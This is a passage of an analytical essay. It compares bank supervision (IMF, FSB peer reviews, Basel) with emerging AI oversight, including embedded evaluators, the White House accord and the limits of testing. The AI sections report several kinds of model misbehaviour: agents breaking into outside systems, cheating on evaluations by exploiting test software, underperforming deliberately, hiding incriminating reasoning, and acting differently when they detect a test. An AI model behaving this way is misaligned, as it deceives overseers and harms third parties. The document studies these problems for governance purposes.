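This leaves four to six assessments a year for the IMF's more than 140 other members. If they all wanted one, each would wait roughly 25 to 35 years for its turn. The balance in the 2025 programme was similar, with seven compulsory assessments and four voluntary ones, according to the IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP)*.

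Assessors can save effort by dividing the work. The IMF's *Austria Financial Sector Assessment Program Technical Note on Selected Issues in Banking* (2026) covers only Austria's supervision of its smaller banks, because the euro-area team had already examined the ECB's supervision of the large ones.

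## Financial Stability Board peer reviews

In a peer review, officials from other member countries assess a country, and their own countries are reviewed later. The FSB, which coordinates financial authorities for the G20, uses these reviews to check whether its members have carried out the reforms they agreed after the crisis of 2007–09. IMF assessments are more external, because the assessors work for the IMF. Basel assessments also rely on officials from other members, but they compare a country's rules with a fixed text and award a grade, while FSB reviewers make recommendations without giving a grade.

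| | FSB peer review | Basel assessment (RCAP) | IMF assessment (FSAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Officials from other members | Officials from other members | IMF staff and outside experts |
| What they examine | One or two topics in one country, or one topic in many countries | Published rules, against the Basel text | The whole financial system and, if the country agrees, its supervisors |
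| Grades | None | Four levels | Four levels for each Core Principle |
| Duty to take part | All members | All members | 47 countries and territories, for the stability part only |

### How a review works

The FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* page describes peer reviews as an obligation of membership, but the FSB's decisions are not binding. Members must therefore undergo review by other members but can ignore their recommendations.

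The FSB runs country reviews, which examine one member closely, and thematic reviews, which compare how countries have dealt with the same problem. Its Standing Committee on Standards Implementation oversees both, and the Plenary, which includes all members, approves the programme. The FSB's secretariat and a small team of officials from other members send the national authorities a questionnaire, and may ask banks and other interested parties for their views. The team drafts a report, the authorities under review comment on it, the committee discusses it, and the FSB publishes it with recommendations. The FSB follows up mostly through later progress reports, which rely heavily on countries' own accounts.

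Most reviews check whether a country has a rule or a power, and leave the question of whether it works for later. One thematic review covered money market funds, which investors use like bank accounts and can withdraw from almost as quickly. Ryozo Himino, who chairs the standing committee, said the review would prepare for a separate assessment of the reforms' effectiveness in 2026, Finadium reported. Some reviews include jurisdictions outside the FSB. One, on crypto-asset rules, covered 37 jurisdictions and found that many had yet to act, according to CoinGeek's *FSB annual report warns gaps in 'crypto' regulation*.

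### The argument from peer pressure

The FSB cannot fine a member, so its reviews have to work through reputation. Because members adopt recommendations by consensus, a published review can show that a country has not done what it agreed to do. Its officials must then explain the failure to counterparts from other countries, whom they meet several times a year and whose help they need with other matters, such as a failing bank that operates in both countries. Investors, newspapers and the country's own parliament may also take notice. If a government finds this pressure harder to bear than the reform, it will reform without legal compulsion.

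Reviews could also help without pressure. A supervisor may admit a weakness more readily to people who do the same job, and the reviewers may take home ideas for their own country.

The effect of a peer review depends largely on who feels the pressure. A central banker may agree with a critical report but be unable to act on it, because the reform needs a law and the parliament has other priorities. The EU's exemptions, which only its legislators could remove, survived its low Basel grade in 2014. Newspapers also have less to report when a review gives no grade, and officials have a reason to be lenient with one another, as in the Basel reviews.

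### Switzerland after Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, collapsed in March 2023 while reporting more capital than regulators required. Customers had been withdrawing money for months. On 19 March the Swiss authorities arranged for its larger rival, UBS, to buy it for 3 billion francs. The Swiss National Bank lent about 168 billion francs at the peak to keep Credit Suisse going. The government guaranteed part of the lending by emergency decree, because Swiss law had no provision for such a guarantee.

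The FSB published its review of Switzerland in February 2024. The reviewers credited the Swiss with real progress on the rules for banks that are too big to fail, and with acting quickly in the Credit Suisse crisis. They recommended more staff for the supervisor FINMA, stronger powers to intervene while a bank is still weakening, and a permanent legal basis for the emergency lending. These gaps matter more than before because UBS is now too large for any Swiss rival to rescue as it rescued Credit Suisse.

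In April 2024 the Swiss government proposed 22 measures, including wider powers for FINMA and a permanent guarantee. In June 2025 it proposed that UBS fully back its foreign subsidiaries with capital, which could require up to $26 billion more. These plans fit the reviewers' advice well, but the advice probably did not prompt them. The collapse of Credit Suisse was reason enough to act. By the end of September 2023, an expert group appointed by the finance ministry had recommended similar steps, and the government had sent parliament a bill for the guarantee. The review did not bring quick results either, since IMF assessors still found significant gaps in FINMA's legal powers in 2025.

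The review's timing was a greater weakness. The FSB had last reviewed Switzerland in 2012, so no country review took place in the years when Credit Suisse was getting into trouble. Türkiye waited almost as long, from 2015 until November 2026. The FSB has 24 member countries, and at two country reviews a year each would have its turn once in 12 years:

24 ÷ 2 = 12

A government has little to fear from its next review if that review is a decade away. The latest review of Turkey is too recent to have had any effect.

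### Emergency funding for failing banks

The FSB's plan for a large failing bank is to turn some of its debt into shares over a weekend, so that investors bear the losses and the bank opens on Monday with enough capital. It may still run out of cash. Suppose it owes depositors 200 billion and they withdraw 15% of that in the first week, because they don't yet trust the repaired bank. It has 12 billion in cash, and the central bank will lend it 10 billion against its best securities:

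200 × 15% − 12 − 10 = 8 billion

Unless somebody lends the last 8 billion, the bank will close even though it owns more than it owes. A public backstop is an advance arrangement for the central bank or the government to lend in this situation, usually with a public guarantee. Under FSB guidance from 2016, a backstop is a last resort. It should be temporary and priced so that banks try private lenders first, and any loss should fall on the failed bank's investors or the rest of the industry.

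Switzerland had to create its backstop in a few days. In October 2025 the FSB listed incomplete funding arrangements among the critical gaps in its members' plans for failing banks. JD Supra's *FSB 2026 Work Programme* lists a thematic review of these arrangements, and the FSB published the results on 9 October. This is a sensible use of peer review, because the FSB looked in other countries for a fault that a crisis had exposed in one. But a backstop usually needs legislation, which no parliament could be expected to pass in two months.

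The FSB agreed on its policy proposals for money market funds in 2021 and published the thematic review in February 2024. About 20 months later, it still listed these funds among the key gaps in its members' reforms.

### The review of the FSB's own monitoring

In 2025 South Africa, then chair of the G20, asked the FSB to examine how well it monitored its members. The FSB chose Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair and former head of supervision at the Federal Reserve, to lead the work. He promised a "balanced and independent review" when the FSB (2025) announced his appointment. The other four reviewers were all members of the FSB's Plenary, so this was another review by peers. One of them, Himino, chairs the committee that oversees the monitoring, so he was partly judging his own work.

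The FSB published its interim report, the *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review*, in October 2025. Quarles found much progress but also a "concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years".

| Reform | Closely monitored as a priority? | Progress by October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives traded outside exchanges | Yes | Largely complete |
| Pay at large financial firms | Yes | Banks ahead of insurers and asset managers |
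| Basel III | Yes | Incomplete |
| Plans for failing banks | Yes | Significant progress, with gaps in funding, legal powers and the conversion of debt into shares |
| Investment funds and other non-bank finance | Yes | Uneven, with gaps in the rules on funds that investors can empty quickly |
| Most other reforms agreed after the crisis | No | Well advanced, with some noticeable gaps |

Members had agreed to all of these reforms. The priority areas get more intensive monitoring and more detailed progress reports, but their progress ranges from nearly finished to uneven, while the reforms that get less attention are mostly well advanced. Close monitoring therefore can't be the main thing that decides whether countries act. It may still help, because the FSB may give priority to the reforms that countries find hardest. The slowdown is stronger evidence against the argument from peer pressure,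 because it happened while the FSB was still monitoring its members.

However, most members do eventually act on the largest reform. By March 2026, about 75% of the Basel Committee's members had adopted the outstanding parts of Basel III or were about to, and the rest had told the committee their plans (Basel Committee, *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III*, 2026). Nobody can observe what members would have done if they hadn't had to report to one another. Banks in countries that adopt the standards also have reason to press their own governments about rivals that aren't held to them, so competition may explain some of what looks like peer pressure.

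The FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, took the findings to the G20's finance ministers and warned them that incomplete reforms left the financial system vulnerable to shocks (FSB, 2025). Ministers were a better audience than supervisors because they can introduce legislation. In March 2026 the FSB announced that the next phase of the review would look for the causes of the slowdown and better ways to promote the reforms (FSB, 2026).

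The final report came out on 14 October 2026. Portfolio's *Figyelmeztetést adtak ki a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026), a Hungarian news article based on a Reuters report, gives its main conclusions. Quarles's group attributed most of the delay to differences in countries' laws, market structures and capacity to make policy. It also found that the FSB had not always taken enough account of these differences, which sometimes made its recommendations needlessly hard to apply or open to dispute.

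If that diagnosis is right, publicity addresses only part of the problem. It can move a government that is able but unwilling to act, but it does much less for a country with too few officials to draft the rules or a market so unlike the others that the standard hardly fits. The diagnosis also suits the group that made it, which was drawn from the FSB's own members. Blaming mainly domestic conditions sounds better than blaming a lack of will, and a government's reluctance can easily pass for a difference in its legal system.

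Bowman, the second person to succeed Quarles as the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, criticised the FSB on other grounds in a speech in Bangkok on the same day. According to The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*, she said that the FSB and the Basel Committee had "relied unquestioningly on incomplete reports" written soon after Silicon Valley Bank failed. She wants supervisors to concentrate on fewer risks, and this criticism supports her position. It still identifies a real limit of peer review, since reviewers learn about a country mainly from its own authorities.

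According to Portfolio, the group's main recommendation is that the FSB should normally begin with high-level principles for new risks, and write detailed requirements only as it comes to understand the risk better. The Basel Committee's experience with operational-risk models supports this. The committee wrote detailed conditions for the models and then had to abolish the models, and a country that had ignored those conditions would have lost little.

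Principles are easy to agree to but hard to check. If the FSB asked countries to make sure that funds can meet "reasonably foreseeable" withdrawals, nearly every member could claim to comply, and a reviewer would struggle to show otherwise. If it instead asked for 30% of a fund's assets to be sellable within a week, a country with a 20% minimum would plainly fall short. Peer pressure depends on failures that everyone can see, so by relying on principles the FSB could end up with a better record of implementation but less influence over what its members do.

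The FSB's work on cross-border payments is an early example of the more flexible approach. The FSB invited countries to write their own action plans and made more use of its regional groups, which include countries outside its membership. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) summarises the FSB's progress report of November 2026, which found that improvements for the people and firms making payments were still "gradual and uneven".

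## Proposals to organise AI oversight in the same way

Oversight of advanced AI already has layers like those in banking, but the upper ones have much less power.

| Layer | Banking | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | Model builders, validators and auditors, working under legal rules | Developers' own capability evaluations and thresholds |
| National | Supervisors who approve models and can penalise banks | AI institutes that test some models by agreement, and an EU office with legal powers |
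| International | The Basel Committee, the IMF and the FSB | A network of institutes that compares ways of testing, and talks between governments |

### Developers judge their own models

A capability threshold works a little like a capital requirement, because a developer whose model reaches it is supposed to add safeguards. But regulators write capital requirements, while each AI developer writes its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI decided that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework, for cyber-attacks. It restricted access to the model's strongest hacking abilities and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later.

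So a developer will sometimes reach an awkward conclusion about its own product, though this one was partly welcome because it also advertised how capable the model was.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. According to Mowshowitz's newsletter article *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the model's tests, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers. In November it estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That range includes Anthropic's figure,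 so the two estimates are compatible.

Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the findings with the threshold in Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had apparently already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold by then.

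METR could publish its disagreement but, unlike a bank supervisor, could not order a correction. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where the company stood in relation to its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### National institutes and their network

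The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some advanced models, sometimes before release. They depend on agreements with the developers, who decide what to share and for how long. Neither body has a general power to demand access to a model, approve it or delay its release. Both also draw on outside specialists. METR lists the UK institute among its partners and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office.

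The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the closest AI equivalent of a bank supervisor. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the serious risks they pose. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. It can also order the developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. These powers apply much less clearly to a model that a company uses only inside its American offices.

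Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Their third joint exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The institutes tested for leaks of private information, fraud and cyber-attacks, with some tests in several languages, mainly to learn how to run such tests reliably.

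The closest equivalent in banking is the Basel Committee's identical-portfolio exercise, in which many banks assessed the same trades. The network does not grade its member institutes or review how well they do their jobs, whereas the IMF does review bank supervisors. China is not a member, but it agreed with the United States in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI.

### What the proposals take from finance

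Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee and governor of the Bank of Spain, urged world leaders in January 2024 to use financial regulation as a blueprint for AI and climate change. He told the Financial Times (2024) that AI could change the course of history, "not necessarily for the good". He wanted to copy the cooperation between countries, which he credited with keeping the financial system stable through a pandemic and two wars.

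Some people doubted the idea when Verdict, a business news site, asked them about it. Suneet Muru, an analyst at the research company GlobalData, said that financial regulators mainly protect a system from shocks, while AI regulators want to keep a broadly beneficial technology safe and under control. Luke Budka, AI director at the firm Definition, objected that anyone can run an open model on a personal computer, beyond the reach of regulators. This objection is weaker for the most advanced models, which need large data centres.

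An AI committee could also copy how the Basel Committee works without copying its rules. The Basel Committee began with a small group of countries that had most of the world's banking capital, consulted widely, and started with a simple accord that it revised over decades. An existing organisation, the Bank for International Settlements, hosted it and provided a permanent secretariat. An AI committee could likewise start with voluntary standards, and train staff and build working relationships before anyone tries to make the standards binding. But the Basel Committee took 13 years to agree its first capital accord, even though it was set up in response to bank failures.

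*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed a system closer to the Basel assessments of national rules. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, and each country would regulate its own companies. The proposal was partly modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' measures against money laundering. Unlike the Basel Committee, the new system would penalise uncertified countries. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from those countries, and would stop exporting the specialised chips and other inputs that AI developers there need.

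*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies. The first would set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor whether they did, combining the work of the Basel Committee and its reviewers. The second would build scientific agreement about risks, the third would spread access to the technology, and the fourth would run joint safety research. Banking has no close equivalent of the last two.

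Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), listed at the machine-learning conference ICML, borrows the most detail from banking. It deals with systems that developers use for their own research and testing. Mehta draws two lessons from the financial crisis: finding a risk is different from acting on it, and checking models one at a time can miss a danger that builds up across an industry.

In the first part of the scheme, developers and others would report dangerous abilities, signs of autonomy and security breaches to a government clearing house, which would pass the reports to specialists who could prepare defences. The second part copies the link between a bank's risk-weighted assets and the capital it must hold. Mehta would track three quantities: Effective Compute-at-Risk, Cumulative Red-Team Hours (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults) and an Alignment Robustness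 Score. A developer whose models gained ability faster would automatically have to strengthen its safeguards. Mehta lists seven ways the scheme could fail and sketches exercises to test it, but it has no track record yet.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has copied another part of banking supervision, the resident examiner. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in outside evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, Anthropic itself compared the evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in banks.

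Evaluators argue for this arrangement on the grounds that testing a finished model comes too late. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber-security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that this problem arose much earlier in development than the final version that outsiders usually see. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its models, which a test of the model alone cannot show. Apollo, which specialises in studying AI systems that deceive their developers, wants outside evaluators to check specific safety claims. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) bases this approach partly on auditing in other industries.

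METR had already tried something similar for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Developers gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole, much as an examiner grades a bank, but each company approved what METR could disclose.

Control over publication then became the main dispute about embedded evaluators. Amodei had said that they should publish their main findings "without editorial control". But on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express based on unnamed sources. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all its discussions,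 and OpenAI denied seeking approval over evaluators' entire reports.

Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. Its six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

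Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs permission to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture and pays it directly. The two firms already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. The partnership gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy, though it is far too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival.

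OpenAI announced its first embedded evaluators on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally).

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and possibly a test of its monitoring |
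| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. That is 24 person-months, compared with about 780 person-months a year for the OCC's resident team at JPMorgan in 2012.

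Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, with access that Transluce does not consider comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on requests for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

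Critics think that these arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no evaluator could read the staff's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI says that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

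Employees may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI fired three people in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputed their account. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right to question staff.

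### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The companies promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
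2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company corrects any faults.

A bank has all four in its model controls, validators, external auditor and board. The accord leaves out the supervisor. It creates no government-appointed auditor or common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and the companies will work out standards among themselves. The text does allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

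### Who pays, who appoints and who can order a halt

| | Resident bank examiner in the US | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Auditor under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The supervisor, largely from compulsory fees on banks | METR, which takes no fee but accepts access and free use of models | Transluce, with OpenAI covering computing and equipment | Left open |
| Who appoints | The supervisor | Anthropic chooses the evaluator | OpenAI chooses the evaluator and approves its staff | The company |
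| Who controls publication | The supervisor, which keeps most findings confidential | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Transluce, subject to redactions and a ban on results about internal models | Left open |
| Who can order a halt | The supervisor, by legal order | Anthropic | OpenAI | The company |

Banks also pay for their own supervision, but a bank cannot withhold its fee over a finding it dislikes, whereas an AI developer can decline to renew an evaluator's access. Nonprofits that do this work for free avoid one conflict of interest, but how much they can do depends on donors.

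Embedded evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners, which is that they can tell the public much more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early test of how much more, although McCandlish says the work was separate from the embedded programme. METR published its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers must still take much of its reasoning on trust, as they do with a bank supervisor. Unlike a supervisor, METR has no legal power to act on what it saw.

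Public authorities can still sue AI companies in the ordinary courts. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

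## Whether the banking design would work for AI

The argument for copying bank supervision depends on seven claims:

1. The company knows its product better than any outsider does.
2. Outsiders can check the company's figures against later events.
3. One test can compare different companies.
4. Authorities can impose penalties in small steps.
5. A standard rule applies when an authority rejects a company's own figures.
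6. Reviewers without legal power can persuade governments to act.
7. The checks keep pace with the things they check.

Banking itself bears out some of these claims only in part.

### The company knows its product best

Banks know their borrowers better than regulators do, but Plosser and Santos found that banks short of capital gave lower risk estimates than other banks did for the same borrowers. AI developers also know more about their models than outsiders do, because they have records of each model's training and internal use and can read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

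Outsiders see much less. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research had three days to test Astra and could read its chain of thought on only two of those days. METR (2026), which reviewed OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, said that a traditional pre-release test cannot show whether a model has learned to evade monitoring. That would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

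But a developer can know more than outsiders and still not know enough. A bank writes the terms of its loans, but nobody at an AI company writes down in advance what a model will be able to do. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic from its agents in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed the problem, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

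No outsider could have done that search without Anthropic's records, but Anthropic did it only after a rival had reported a similar problem. A developer's own tests are therefore a reasonable starting point, as long as someone else can examine the same records.

### Outsiders can check the figures against events

Supervisors can check a bank's trading model against about 250 results a year, but they cannot directly check a loss that should occur once in a thousand years. Some claims about AI are also easy to check. Suppose a developer says that its model breaks the rules in fewer than 1% of tasks. If the true rate were 1% and the trials were independent, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 trials would be:

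0.99^300 = 4.9%

About 300 trials without a failure are enough to be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend that surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication use a shortcut and divide three by the number of operations. Here, that gives 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 473 trials to support the same claim.

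| Claimed maximum failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |

The trials must also be independent. If a developer runs 30 scenarios ten times each, the 300 results may provide little more evidence than 30 would, because a model often behaves the same way each time it is given the same scenario.

Developers can produce large samples of ordinary work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra, and an automated monitor found no misbehaviour of the most severe kind, which forms part of a broader plan. By the surgeons' rule, the rate of such misbehaviour should be below about 55 in a million tasks. But that holds only if the monitor can detect such plans. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information.

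Rare disasters do not provide a long series of outcomes against which to check predictions. Developers cannot have an AI model attack a real power grid 3,000 times, and a simulated attack may not show what would happen in a real one. They have records of many small incidents but none of the catastrophes that capability thresholds are meant to prevent. Banks' operational-risk models, since abolished, had a similar problem because they estimated huge, rare losses largely from small, frequent ones.

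A defender of the banking design could reply that a capability threshold doesn't need a probability, because it depends on whether a model can do something dangerous, and a single success shows that it can. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) agree in *The Evaluation Differential* that such a capability claim remains sound even if a model behaves differently in tests and in ordinary use.

An institute can put more trust in a test result showing that a model has reached a capability threshold than in one showing that it has not. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, but the testers may also have given it poor instructions or tools, or it may have underperformed deliberately. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when told to. Prescott's advice to audit banks most often when they claim to need the least capital would suit AI well.

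### Models that recognise a test

An AI model, unlike a loan, may be able to behave better because an examiner is watching. The next table gives the share of runs in which a model's chain of thought showed that it suspected it was being tested.

| Model and setting | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Astra in Apollo's tests, at maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| Astra in Apollo's tests, at very high effort | 41.1% |
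| GPT-5.5 in Apollo's tests, at very high effort | 27.7% |
| Astra in OpenAI's replay of past coding tasks | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in the same replay | 2.8% |
| The original work, done by several models | 0.76% |

Apollo rarely saw Astra misbehave, but concluded that this was not substantial evidence either way because the model often suspected it was being tested and Apollo had little time.

The true rates may be higher, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic says its model Mythos 5 shows significant awareness of being tested and does not always put it into words. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic's research on models' internal activity, which found signs that models recognised a test in about 26% of the problems in a standard programming test and in fewer than 1% of real conversations.

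They also prove that an average score cannot reveal whether a model behaves differently when tested. For example, one model might behave well in every test and badly in all real use, while another behaves well half the time in both. If an evaluator mixes equal numbers of test-like and realistic tasks, both models score 50%, so the evaluator has to score the two kinds of task separately. In another example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, which is within the safety limit of 10%. If its awareness of being tested reduces scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%.

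It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour in practice. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that a model took more covert actions when OpenAI and Apollo suppressed its reasoning about its situation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of models that anyone can download. It also notes that effects found elsewhere vary in size and direction.

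Recognising a test could even make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation, and Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. The institute could not tell how far Astra did this because it believed the targets were fake. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, the number fell to 2 in 500. A supervisor that doubts a bank's default estimates can add a safety margin, but a supervisor of AI would not know whether to adjust a figure like this up or down.

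Testing models on real work helps. On replayed tasks, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, even after OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test. Monitoring after release provides real events, much as daily losses do for a trading model. Both methods detect common faults well but are poor at catching a rare one that a model conceals.

### One test can compare companies

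Supervisors can have banks assess the same hypothetical positions and ask those with outlying results to explain them. The AI equivalent would be to give every developer's model the same tasks.

METR does this with more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It reports a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In some tasks, Sol exploited the test software to learn about hidden checks, and in another it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored those attempts:

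| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, even though the tester, model and data are the same. The choice also affects how companies rank. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Mythos model. At 270 hours, Sol would have been far ahead of the estimates for both.

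The right scoring rule depends on the purpose of the test. A customer who wants working software should count cheating as failure. But a government worried about hacking should be cautious about scoring it that way, because a model that breaks into the test software has shown some skill at hacking.

The Basel Committee faced a milder version of this problem and narrowed the spread by recalculating banks' figures with common methods. AI institutes could likewise agree on how to treat cheating before they test. METR also helped by publishing all three figures, which showed readers how little they could rely on any one of them. METR still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend. That judgement is reasonable, but ranking companies would require better measurements.

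### Penalties come in small steps

A supervisor can raise a bank's capital requirement by any amount without stopping its business, as Westpac's case showed, but a capability threshold either halts training or does not. If a halt is the only penalty, an authority may hesitate to impose it, just as a supervisor may hesitate to withdraw approval for a weak bank's model. A developer would also have a strong reason to produce a test result just below the threshold.

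Many safeguards can be applied in degrees, though. When OpenAI decided that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyber-attacks, it encrypted saved copies of the model and tightened their isolation. It restricted the model's use inside the company at first, monitored all work in which the model used tools, and paused only the work that did not yet meet the new rules. A regulator could order measures like these one at a time.

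*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes tightening such controls gradually, based on trends over weeks or a few quarters, but immediately if a model crosses a dangerous threshold announced in advance. Relying on trends gives a developer less to gain from manipulating a single result, and the immediate tightening deals with sudden jumps.

Someone outside the company must have the authority to impose the steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that bank supervision works because the bank cannot cut off the supervisor's pay and the supervisor has a known series of increasingly strong responses, ending in a power to act. They say that Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators lacks all three features. They propose a contract that would let an outside supervisor block very large training runs, the release of highly capable models, and the use of autonomous agents outside an isolated environment.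 They acknowledge that having such powers is not enough, since FINMA used many of its powers on Credit Suisse but never the strongest.

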